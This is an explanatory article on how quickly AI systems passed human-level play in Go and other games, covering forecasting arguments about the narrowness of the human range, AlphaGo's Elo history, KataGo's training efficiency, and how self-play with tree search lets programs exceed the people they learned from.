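# How fast AI passes human level in games and tests, and what that means for milestones set by human standards

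## What does the claim say?

Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think human-level performance is the wrong milestone for forecasters to watch. In their view, AI systems reach it quickly and keep improving, so reaching it is a poor guide to what comes next. People who build AI tend to judge it against people, for example by whether a program plays chess as well as a grandmaster or does as well on a bar exam as the average law graduate. The example these writers use most often is Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete for territory.

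Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, describes how quickly Go programs improved. In 1997 the best program in the world, Handtalk, won a prize by beating an 11-year-old child who had given it a head start of eleven stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the eighteen-time world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Programs thus took about eighteen years to go from needing a head start against a child to beating a champion. As late as September 2015, six months before AlphaGo beat Lee, no program had beaten a professional in an even game.

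According to Smart Games, the website of the Go programmer David Fotland, the children were local youth champions about twelve years old, typically ranked 5 or 6 dan, a high amateur rank. *Million-dollar prize on offer*, on computer-go.info, puts them level with the strongest players in Europe. Alexander later worded the claim a little more carefully in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, writing of "heavily-handicapped children" and of twenty years.

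"Human level" is a useful term only when it means performing as well as a stated group of people, such as beginners, professionals or the world champion, on a stated task. The human range is the span of performance from a beginner to the best human. The crossing time is how long the best AI system takes to get from the bottom of that range, or another stated point in it, to the top.

### The argument in steps

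Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. The human range is a small part of the range of possible performance.
2. Nothing in the training method stops at the top of the human range.
3. Improvement continues past the top at the same pace or faster.
4. So an AI system spends only a short time near human level.

For forecasters, the claim implies that a milestone set at human level, such as the first AI to hold a seat on a company board, marks a point that AI systems surpass soon after reaching it.

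The essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* makes the usual case for the first premise. It argues that human intelligence is "not a natural plateau" because accidents of biology set its limits, among them the speed at which neurons fire and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. A computer has neither limit. This is a fair reason to think there is room above us, but it supports the second premise less, because a program could have room to improve and still learn from material that goes no higher than the level of the people who produced it.

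The width of the human range matters beyond games. The discussion post *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* explains that the wider the range, the more time the world has between AI good enough to change the economy and AI good enough to threaten human survival.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

The best-known case for a narrow human range is a drawing that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He wrote that in everyday life we picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He proposed a longer line, with mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, the last two almost touching, and a long stretch to the right of Einstein. He reasoned that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts in the same arrangement, and that their brains differ very little from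 each other compared with how much either differs from a chimpanzee's.

Yudkowsky recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a 2006 conference and said that Einstein belonged far off to the right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted the comparison and used it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and again in a TED talk, from which CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published an excerpt. In the talk, Bostrom said of AI progress that "the train doesn't stop at humanville station". He described AI taking many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more still to reach the village idiot, then passing the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later".

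Alexander put numbers on the drawing. He made up two scales of intelligence, warning in capitals that real IQ does not work this way. On both scales, he assumed that computers start at the level of a rat in 2020 and gain two points a year.

| | First scale: points | Year reached | Second scale: points | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 2030 | 60 | 2035 |
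| Village idiot | 60 | 2045 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2065 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2115 | 100 | 2055 |

Computers take fifty years to get from the average human to Einstein on the first scale, but one year on the second. Five years after that, they are as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot, a step that takes seventy years on the first scale. Alexander's dates after 2020 on the first scale are five years later than his two-points rule implies, but the gaps between the humans are the same.

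Alexander argues for the second scale on evolutionary grounds. By his figures, it took some fifty million years and major changes to the brain to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees. It took about five million years and minor changes to get from chimpanzees to humans, and no evolution at all to get from the average human to Einstein. If points on the scale stand for evolutionary work, Einstein belongs right next to the average human.

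But points could stand for something else. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, distinguishes how well someone performs from how much effort it would take to build a machine that performs as well. The human range looks wide when measured by performance. In one sitting of the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest, a third of the entrants scored nothing while someone scored 100. For most tasks, according to AI Impacts, some people do no better than a person in a coma would. The argument about crossing times instead depends on the effort needed to build the machine. It infers from the similarity of human brains that the human range is small by that measure.

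Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, denied that they show this. She described a yard full of rocket cars that look much alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. Someone building a new car that cannot yet match the slowest of them should not expect it to shoot ahead once it reaches two miles an hour. The slow car in the yard may be a rocket car with a broken fuel tank, which an afternoon's repair would make fast because nearly all the design work is already done. The new car still needs two centuries of engineering.

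Grace also offered an explanation for why people differ so much in ability. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, natural selection removes some of them, and the balance between the two leaves a spread of ability. That spread would exist whether or not better brains were hard to design, so it doesn't show how hard they are to design. Her oddest example, which is hard to answer, is that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the level of the dead years ago without quickly reaching the level of the living.

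This means we can't infer from the similarity of human brains that AI will cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that the crossing is slow. Only the record of AI progress can settle that, and Grace's data on games, including the decades AI took in chess, mostly count against Yudkowsky's view. Alexander found those data "overall very convincing". In response, he tried a third invented scale, with mice at 10, chimpanzees at 20, the village idiot at 50, the average person at 100 and Einstein at 200, so that most of the climb is within the human range.

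### Fast progress and accelerating progress

On Alexander's first two scales, computers gain a constant two points a year. They pass from the average human to Einstein fifty times faster on the second scale only because Einstein sits two points above the average human there, instead of a hundred. People often confuse such a fast crossing with the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI systems will speed up the work of making better AI systems. In the podcast interview AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), Grace described the arguments for fast progress around human level as distinct from an intelligence explosion.

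The words "or faster" in the third premise allow for an intelligence explosion, which *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, relies on. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as a person across most mental work. The chapter forecasts that hundreds of millions of AGIs could automate AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

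Alexander works a small example. An AI starts on 1 January at a rate of forty breakthroughs a year in AI research, one every nine days or so, and each breakthrough makes it about 10 percent faster. The first arrives around 10 January, the second on 18 January, the third on 25 January. Those dates fit a wait that shrinks by a tenth each time, and the waits then add up to

9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 90 days.

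An unlimited number of breakthroughs would fit before the first days of April. Alexander calls this growth exponential, but it is steeper, since exponential growth never becomes infinite on a fixed date. In his account, the AI makes one breakthrough a second by late on 29 March, and the process stops only at some physical limit. This result depends on the assumed 10 percent. If each breakthrough also made the next one correspondingly harder to find, the AI would keep making one every nine days.

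A human-level AI could also jump ahead by moving to faster hardware. AlphaGo ran at about 0.5 petaflops, a measure of computing speed, while the fastest supercomputer of 2016, China's TaihuLight, ran at almost 100. Alexander suggests that a human-level AI moved from the first to the second might think two hundred times faster without being any cleverer. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group thread on Bostrom's book, doubted that such gains would still be available, because if more hardware is cheap and helps, the builders will probably have bought it on the way to human level.

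The first premise determines how much any of this matters to the argument. If the range of human ability is narrow, AI can pass through it quickly at a steady rate of progress, but if the range is wide, a quick passage requires an explanation of why progress would speed up within that range.

### Measuring strength with Elo ratings

Both versions assume that minds can be ordered from less to more intelligent. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that this assumption is separate from any claim about speed, and that without such an order there is no quantity to grow exponentially. They doubt that general intelligence can be ordered this way. One can combine scores on many tasks into a single number, but another, about equally defensible choice of tasks and weights could give a very different result.

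Even a single agreed number can mislead. Alexander considers the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice have 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is bigger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is bigger as a difference (5 points against 2).

Board games avoid much of this trouble, because somebody wins. *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified*, an essay on how loosely people use that word, allows that in chess the question has a clear answer. Chess also has a scale on which a gap of a given size always means the same thing. It is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, then

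expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0.

- A gap of 100 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.562), or 0.64. The stronger player takes about 64 percent of the points, which is a clear edge but leaves plenty of games to the weaker side.
- A gap of 400 gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 0.91, ten points for every one the opponent takes.
- A gap of 1,000 gives 1 / (1 + 0.00316), or 0.997. The weaker player can expect one point in about 317.

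Every further 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at around 800 and the highest rating any human has held at 2882. The formula gives a ratio of about 160,000 to one between those two. Nobody could check that ratio by having them play each other; the ratings rest on long chains of games between players closer in strength. AI Impacts notes that chess programs have probably raised the top of the human range, because the best players learn from them.

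Elo ratings are not capped at the level of the best human, so a program that beats everyone can still earn a higher rating by beating other programs. Researchers can therefore state both when a program passed human level and how far above it the program is. Elo does not measure effort, and a hundred points near the top may take a programmer far more or far less work than a hundred near the bottom.

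### Three intervals

Once the task and the human range are defined, one can ask how long each stage of AI's progress took. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) splits the history of a game into three intervals that people often merge when they argue about "human level".

The first stage runs from the earliest attempt to the level of a human beginner. In Go, it began with a 1968 program and ended by 1987 at the latest, so it took less than nineteen years. Grace says these dates are rough because early programs did not play in human tournaments, so she relied on informed guesses by people who knew the programs.

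The second, the full crossing time, runs from beginner to better than the best human. In Go it was more than thirty years. Grace dates its end to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. A stronger version followed within months.

The third interval covers everything beyond the best human. Grace gives it as three years, from 2017 to 2020, but it ends in 2020 only because she was writing then. A short third interval in a table like hers may mean only that AI passed the best human recently.

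Bostrom's train metaphor covers all three intervals. AI takes a long time to reach the bottom of the human range, passes through the range very quickly, and then keeps improving beyond it. In Go, however, programs also took a long time to get through the human range. Both of Alexander's figures come from this second interval. His eighteen years begin at least a decade into it, with a program that could already beat beginners, and his six months cover only the climb from professional to champion level. The claim that AI spends little time near human level is much easier to defend for that last climb than for the whole range.

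## How fast did Go programs pass the best players?

Go ranks rise from about 30 kyu for beginners to 1 kyu, then from 1 to 7 dan for strong amateurs and from 1 to 9 dan for professionals. Computer programs played at amateur level for more than forty years, then passed through the professional ranks in about fifteen months.

### The amateur years

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, for a thesis on pattern recognition. Its playing strength is unknown. A 1983 article put the best programs at about 20 kyu, the level of a novice, and Grace roughly dates their passing human beginners to 1987. Yet in 1996 the researchers Tim Klinger and David Mechner still described the best programs as beginners, and in 2003 the programs on one internet server ranked between 20 and 15 kyu. The 1987 date is reasonable if a beginner is someone who has just learned the rules, but it could be off by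 more than a decade if the word means a casual player with a year or two of experience.

Handtalk's 1997 win with an eleven-stone head start was a good result for its time. Three years earlier another program, Go Intellect, had lost all three of its games against young players despite a fifteen-stone handicap. In 1998 very strong players could give programs 25 or 30 stones and still win. Programmers in those years wrote Go knowledge into their programs by hand. By 2001 a competitive program might contain 50 to 100 modules for things like standard corner openings, and it could still lose a game it had otherwise played well because of a single bad move. Programs built this way never got past intermediate amateur level.

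In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which needs much less of that knowledge. To judge a move, the program plays many games to the end from the resulting position, largely at random, and counts how many it wins. It then runs more of these playouts for the moves that have done well so far. By 2009 such programs could hold low dan ranks on KGS, an online Go server. Zen reached 5 dan there in 2011, which made it stronger than the great majority of Go players. Coulom's own program, Crazy Stone, reached 6 dan in March 2014. Later that year it played a best-of-five match on even terms against Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur. Crazy Stone won the first game by a point and a half but lost the match.

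Programs still needed a head start to beat professionals, but it was shrinking. MogoTW beat a 5-dan professional with seven handicap stones in 2010. Zen beat the 9-dan Masaki Takemiya with four stones in 2012, and Crazy Stone beat another 9-dan, Yoshio Ishida, with four in 2013.

### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was the European champion Fan Hui, a 2-dan, which is near the bottom of the professional ranks. They played in London in October 2015, and AlphaGo won all five formal games. Fan won two of the five informal games, which allowed less time per move. Miles Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published by the Future of Life Institute the day before AlphaGo's next match, that most press reports left out those two wins.

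That match, against Lee Sedol in Seoul, ran from 9 to 15 March 2016. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. Lee had said after the Fan Hui games that he could beat AlphaGo, and he may well have been right about the October version.

On 29 December 2016, an account named Magister began playing professionals on the Tygem server. By 4 January it had won sixty games and lost none. The player was AlphaGo Master, a new version of AlphaGo. In May 2017, Master played Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player since late 2014, in Wuzhen, China, and won all three games. It won the first by half a point, but that margin is a poor measure of how close the game was, because DeepMind trained the program on who won and not on the score, so a large win counted no more than a small one.

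In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without studying human games. After three days of training, it beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for forty days, beat Master by 89 games to 11.

Fan, Lee, Ke and Master's online opponents played 73 formal games against AlphaGo between them, and won one.

### How far above the best humans?

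Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They ran a tournament among the versions of AlphaGo at five seconds a move and gave each an Elo rating. GPUs are graphics chips that also suit neural networks, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

| Version | Result against people | Elo rating | Hardware while playing | Training time |
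|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, 5–0 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | not stated |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, 4–1 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | several months |
| AlphaGo Master | professionals online, 60–0; Ke Jie, 3–0 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | not stated |
| AlphaGo Zero | none | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | 40 days |

AlphaGo Zero used the four TPUs in the hardware column to play a game. Training it took far more hardware, including 64 GPUs just to update the network and other machines to generate the 29 million practice games.

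The Lee version is rated 595 Elo points above the Fan version, so it should win about 97 percent of the games between them. Master is 1,119 points above Lee, so Lee should win about one game in 630 against it. Zero is 327 points above Master and should win 87 percent of their games. Zero won 89 percent when they played a match, which is a fair check on the ratings because the programs had two hours each instead of the five seconds a move used for the ratings.

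It checks how the programs compare with one another, but placing people on the same scale is harder. Lee Sedol won one of five games against a program rated 3,739. The program's 80 percent score corresponds to a gap of 241 points, which would put Lee at about 3,500. But five games is a very small sample. If two players were evenly matched, a given one would still win at least four of the five games nearly 20 percent of the time.

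The blog post *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero's rating more than 1,500 points above the best human players. Taken literally, a 1,500-point gap means the best human would win about one game in 5,600.

There are good reasons not to take AlphaGo's ratings literally. Silver and colleagues included the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because, they wrote, the ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". Only those two five-game matches tie the scale to human players, and the two weakest versions played them. Ratings above 3,739 rest on games between programs. A thousand-point lead gained in such games may overstate a program's advantage against people, because a program that trained against something very like its opponent may have learned to punish mistakes that few people would notice or know how to exploit.

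Master's games against people give a more cautious estimate of its lead. It won all 63, including three against Ke Jie. A player who wins nineteen games in twenty, which corresponds to a lead of about 510 points, would have only a 4 percent chance of such a run, so Master was probably better than that. The games between programs put Master some 1,360 points above Lee Sedol. The human games are consistent with that margin, but they only support one of about 500 points. Even the smaller figure leaves little doubt that by early 2017 the best Go player was a program.

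### The ten-year forecasts

Before the Fan Hui match became public, some experts thought a program that could beat the best professionals was a decade or more away. Coulom, a leading expert on Go programs, said so in *Wired* magazine. A ten-year forecast made in 2014 or 2015 would put that win in 2024 or 2025, eight or nine years after Lee lost.

The handicap games show why such a forecast seemed reasonable. On 23 March 2016, eight days after the match in Seoul ended, Zen beat the professional Kobayashi Koichi with three handicap stones. Programs other than AlphaGo had gone from seven stones to three in about six years, and at that rate they would have needed no stones by late 2020. They had gained only one stone from 2013 to 2016, and at that slower rate they would have needed none by 2025. Neither date is very reliable, because the opponents differed in strength. Still, someone who extended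 the trend in the programs they knew would have come close to Coulom's answer.

Other forecasters did better. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years, which was one year too early. Michael Bowling, who had led work on a program that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage at a conference in early 2015 that superhuman Go was five years away at most. Game-AI researchers at another gathering around that time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

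Brundage argues from these examples that the well-known claim that experts were surprised rests on a few quotations, since no one had surveyed them properly. He also concedes that Yamashita might have predicted a later date if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015, because progress on KGS had slowed by then. So the one good extrapolation was partly lucky in its timing.

The ten-year forecasts didn't account for a change in who was working on Go. Facebook had one or two people on its Go program, while DeepMind had fifteen to twenty people and much more computing power for AlphaGo. The progress of small teams on modest machines is little help in predicting when a large company will take up the problem.

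### How much of the jump was hardware?

Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, called AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". The ratings support his description. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the program of that name, puts Crazy Stone at about 1,900 and AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui, at 3,144 on the same scale.

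Brundage replied that those two programs ran on very different hardware. Crazy Stone used somewhat fewer than 48 CPUs and no GPUs. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on many configurations, the largest with 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. The smallest, with 48 CPUs and one GPU, had a rating of about 2,200. Brundage judged this only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no better than the newest experimental Zen, which had briefly held 7 dan on KGS that January. On these rough figures, running AlphaGo on more hardware accounted for about three-quarters of the rating gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Fan.

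Other Go programs were also improving. Facebook's program had gained two or three dan ranks in a few months and held a solid 5 dan. Like the new Zen, it used neural networks. Even without AlphaGo, Go programs would probably have improved quickly in 2016, though from a much lower level.

Brundage also took the same tests to suggest that humans occupy "a fairly small band" of the possible skill levels, because AlphaGo went from amateur to professional strength with more hardware and the same algorithm. How small the band looks depends on the unit used to measure it. Going from one GPU to 280 takes about eight doublings. If affordable computing power doubles every two years, a small team that waited for prices to fall would need about sixteen years to make the same progress. DeepMind made it quickly because it could pay for all eight doublings at once.

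Hardware explains much less of AlphaGo's improvement after the Lee match. AlphaGo Master was more than a thousand Elo points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, even though it played on 4 TPUs instead of 48. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of games to find out which design changes mattered. A newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added around 600 more. Brundage wrote before any of this was public, and his caution about AlphaGo's algorithms looks less justified for 2017 than for 2015.

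The argument about fast crossings assumes that improvement continues at the same pace or faster past the top of the human range, and the same ratings allow a rough test of this. AlphaGo gained nearly 120 points a month from the Fan Hui match to Master's first online games, keeping up that pace for about nine months after passing Lee's level. The pace then fell by more than two-thirds, to about 35 points a month, from Master to AlphaGo Zero. These rates use the dates on which DeepMind showed each version, which may be well after the work was done, and AlphaGo Zero was also handicapped by starting without human games.

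### Decades or months

AI took either decades or months to master Go, depending on when you start counting.

| Starting point | Date | Time until the win over Lee Sedol |
|---|---|---|
| First Go program | 1968 | 48 years |
| Better than human beginners | 1987 at the latest | at least 29 years |
| Handtalk's handicap win | 1997 | about 18 years |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 | about 10 years |
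| 5 dan amateur on KGS | 2011 | about 5 years |
| First even-game win over a professional | October 2015 | 5 months |

Grace's count of more than thirty years extends to the win over Ke Jie. She grants that three games do not prove Master was the better player, so she relies on AlphaGo Zero's 89 wins in 100 games against Master. If Master would have beaten Ke in more than 11 percent of games, AlphaGo Zero would beat him in more than half. This holds if strength carries over between opponents as the Elo formula assumes. Master won all three games, so its true win rate against Ke could be much lower than that result suggests and still exceed 11 percent.

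By 2011, the Go program Zen had already passed the level of most people who play the game. For the next five years, programs were better than nearly all amateurs but worse than professionals. Accounts that describe a leap from losing to children to beating the champion leave this period out. It matters when using Go as a guide to other fields, because a program at Zen's level would already have been useful in a job where good amateur work is enough.

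The time is even shorter when measured within a single training run. Three hours into its first run, AlphaGo Zero was chasing captures greedily, much as a human beginner does. By 36 hours it had outperformed the version that beat Lee. But the run could only be this short because researchers had already spent years finding a method that worked, so the dates in the table are a better guide to how long Go programs took to pass the best players the first time.

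### KataGo and the falling cost

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so other programmers rebuilt it from the published papers. At first this took a lot of computing power. Facebook's version, ELF OpenGo, trained for about two weeks on 2,000 V100s, which are data-centre GPUs. That is 74 GPU-years, or the work one such chip would do in 74 years. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, which also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, used about 41 TPU-years in its main Go run.

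*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that passed ELF after 19 days of training on at most 28 V100 GPUs. Like ELF, KataGo started from random play without human games, but it needed 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of ELF's total. In three 400-game matches against ELF under different time settings, KataGo won 239, 246 and 254 games, a small but consistent advantage of roughly 70 to 95 Elo points.

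The saving came from many modest changes. Wu measured the effect of each by removing it, training the program for about two days, and working out how much longer it would need to match the full version.

| Change | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point of the board, as well as who wins | 1.65 times |
| Letting the network take in the whole board at once | 1.60 times |
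| Supplying some Go-specific information, such as which stones are open to certain captures | 1.55 times |
| Searching deeply on only some moves, so as to finish more games | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Exploring unusual moves without learning to copy the bad ones | 1.25 times |

Multiplying these together gives a factor of about nine. Wu thinks the true figure is higher because several of the changes were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering.

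The first change in the table is to train the program on who owned each point at the end of the game, as well as on who won. This shows which parts of the board the program evaluated wrongly, which the result alone does not.

Even the two-day test runs, which used fewer than thirty GPUs, reached roughly the strength of a human professional. Several hobbyists used a single GPU to train the program from scratch to strong or top amateur level in days, a level Go programmers had first reached after more than forty years of work.

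KataGo has kept improving since. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a paper about weaknesses that let specially trained opponents defeat KataGo, calls it the strongest Go program publicly available at the time. Its latest networks then were stronger than the original and had taken over 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days to train, compared with 513 for the first run. That is nearly thirty times as much computing, but at about 41 GPU-years, it is still little more than half of what Facebook used for ELF.

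## How does a program get better than the people it learned from?

A program that only copies people usually ends up about as good as the players it copies, but it can surpass them by learning from its own games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts that DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict expert players' moves, using 30 million positions from human games, and then had it play against itself. AlphaGo Zero skipped the first stage, started from random moves and became much stronger than AlphaGo.

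### Learning by imitation

A network that imitates human players takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability. For each position from a real game, training adjusts the network to make the player's move more probable. The network isn't rewarded for winning, so if most experts make the same mistake in some position, a perfectly trained imitator makes it too.

The imitator can still play somewhat better than the people it learned from. In a certain position, a hundred equally good players might each find the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise make one of a dozen different blunders, each 5 percent of the time. A network that learns these frequencies exactly will play just like one of the hundred if it picks moves in the same proportions, but if it always picks the most common move, it will never blunder in that position.

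Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of both results in *Transcendence*. A network that picks moves in the proportions it learned scores the average of the players it learned from, which can't be higher than the best player's score. If it always picks the most likely move, it is in effect taking a majority vote, which can beat every player as long as they make different mistakes.

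They also tested this on chess, using games from Lichess. They trained each network only on players rated below some limit and gave it only the written moves, not the board or the rules. The network trained on players rated up to 1,000 reached about 1,500, and so did the one trained on players up to 1,300. These are Glicko-2 ratings, which work much like Elo. A third network, trained on players up to 1,500, did no better than the best of those players. Always picking the most likely move raised the chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average. Most of the benefit came from a few positions, with gains of more than five points in some.

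Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because its examples were too alike. A player rated 1,000 is something like a 1,500 player who blunders more often, so removing the blunders leaves 1,500-level play, but removing a 1,500 player's blunders doesn't leave 2,000-level play. They also found that the moves in the 1,500 data varied less from player to player, which supports their explanation. But the experiment doesn't rule out that a small network playing without being given the board position might have stalled near 1,500 whatever its data. Zhang and colleagues also caution that averaging out errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions a human expert couldn't.

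### Search as the teacher

A program that learns by imitation needs a better player to copy, and it runs out of them once it matches the world champion. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) avoided this limit by having the program learn from its own search. They tested this method, called expert iteration, on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of stones. DeepMind independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero, which used roughly 100,000 times as much computation in training as the Hex program.

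Anthony and colleagues started with ordinary imitation, training a network to copy the choices of a Monte Carlo tree search that simulated 10,000 games for each move. Playing without any search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the tree search, so the two were about equally strong.

Then they put the network inside the search to steer it towards moves the network rated as likely. The combination beat the original search in 97 percent of games, a gain of about 600 Elo points, even though consulting the network halved the search's speed. Doubling the number of simulated games in the original search gave a win rate of only 56 percent, a gain of about 40 points.

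The stronger search could now train a new network, which made the search stronger again. In the longer runs, later networks without search comfortably beat earlier networks that used it. This is good evidence that the gains build on one another.

The finished program won 75 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both simulated the same number of games, and 59 percent when MoHex simulated ten times as many. Versions of MoHex, which used a hand-made theorem prover to rule out bad moves, had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009. The new program started with only the rules. But it may not have been the best Hex program, because a newer MoHex, about 250 points stronger than version 1.0 on a larger board, wasn't available for a match.

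In AlphaGo Zero's form, the loop runs as follows:

1. The network proposes moves and estimates who is winning.
2. Tree search uses the proposals and estimates to look ahead, and usually settles on better moves than the network proposed.
3. The program plays one of those moves and carries on in the same way to the end of the game.
4. Training shifts the network's proposals towards the search's choices, and its estimates towards the actual results.
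5. The updated network goes back to step 1.

### The selection rule and the training loss

A search consists of many playouts. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch* breaks a playout into three steps. The program follows moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position. The program then goes back up the line of moves, updating each move's average with the evaluation. Unlike older programs, AlphaGo Zero doesn't finish the game with random moves.

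On the way down, the program has to choose which move to follow. Wu gives the rule for KataGo, which works like AlphaZero's. At each position the program follows the move *c* with the highest score:

score(*c*) = V(*c*) + *k* × P(*c*) × √N / (1 + N(*c*))

- V(*c*) is the average evaluation of the positions reached so far through move *c*. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, a guide from an open-source chess project, puts evaluations on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
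- P(*c*) is the probability the network gave the move before any search.
- N(*c*) is the number of playouts that have already gone through the move, and N is the total for all moves in that position.
- *k* sets how much weight unexplored moves get. KataGo uses 1.1.

The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves that the network rated highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search runs more playouts through a move.

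Training then adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the loss, which measures how far its outputs were from their targets. KataGo's basic loss for one position is

L = −*g* Σ z(*r*) log ẑ(*r*) − Σ π(*m*) log π̂(*m*) + λ‖θ‖²

- *r* is a result, win or loss. z(*r*) is 1 for the result that occurred and 0 for the other, and ẑ(*r*) is the probability the network gave it.
- *m* is a legal move. π(*m*) is the share of playouts the search gave it, and π̂(*m*) is the probability the network gave it.
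- θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers. The last term discourages very large ones, which helps to keep the network from memorising its examples.
- *g* and λ are fixed weights, 1.5 and 0.00003 in KataGo.

AlphaGo Zero measures the error in the predicted result a little differently, by squaring it, but aims at the same targets.

### One position through one cycle

Suppose Black has three sensible moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and estimates Black's chance of winning at 55 percent. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

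At first the three moves look equally good, so the rule splits the playouts roughly in proportion to the network's probabilities. After 100 playouts, A has had 60, B 30 and C 10. By then some playouts have gone deep enough to show that White has a good answer to A, and the three moves' averages now differ.

| Move | V | P | Playouts so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.10 + 1.1 × 0.6 × 10 / 61 = 0.21 |
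| B | 0.20 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.20 + 1.1 × 0.3 × 10 / 31 = 0.31 |
| C | −0.30 | 0.1 | 10 | −0.30 + 1.1 × 0.1 × 10 / 11 = −0.20 |

The next playout goes through B, as do most of the later ones. The search still tries A occasionally, because B's bonus shrinks with each playout through B. AlphaZero used 800 playouts for each move. If the averages stay the same, A will have had about 160 of them by the end, B about 630 and C still 10. The search will have turned the network's 60, 30 and 10 percent into 20, 79 and 1 percent.

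The program plays B, and Black eventually wins. For this position, the part of the loss that concerns moves is 1.08 (in natural logarithms). If the network matched the search exactly, it would fall to 0.55, the lowest value possible here. Training moves the network partway toward that match and also raises its estimate of Black's chances above 55 percent. A single win is weak evidence about one position, since Black may have won because of a blunder fifty moves later. Over millions of positions, such effects largely cancel out.

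When a similar position comes up again, the network will favour B from the start, so the search can use its 800 playouts to explore what happens after B and may find something even better.

A program that proposes good moves has to search much less. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it played against, examined 70 million.

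### An opponent of the right strength

The two formulas use only the rules of the game and the program's own play, with no human moves or ratings, so the training signal doesn't run out when the program catches up with people. The argument about fast crossings assumes that nothing in the training method stops at the top of the human range. That assumption is correct for this method but doubtful for pure imitation.

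Self-play also supplies an evenly matched opponent at every stage. A beginner who only plays champions loses every game, and a certain loss doesn't show which moves were better. In information theory, the result of an even game carries one bit of information, while the result of a game that one side wins 99 times in 100 carries about 0.08 bits. When a program plays itself, both sides improve together, so the games stay close. Human players lose this advantage near the top, where they run out of stronger opponents.

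As a further safeguard, KataGo replaces its current network only if the new one wins at least 100 of 200 test games against it. AlphaGo Zero ran a similar test, but Anthony and colleagues managed without one.

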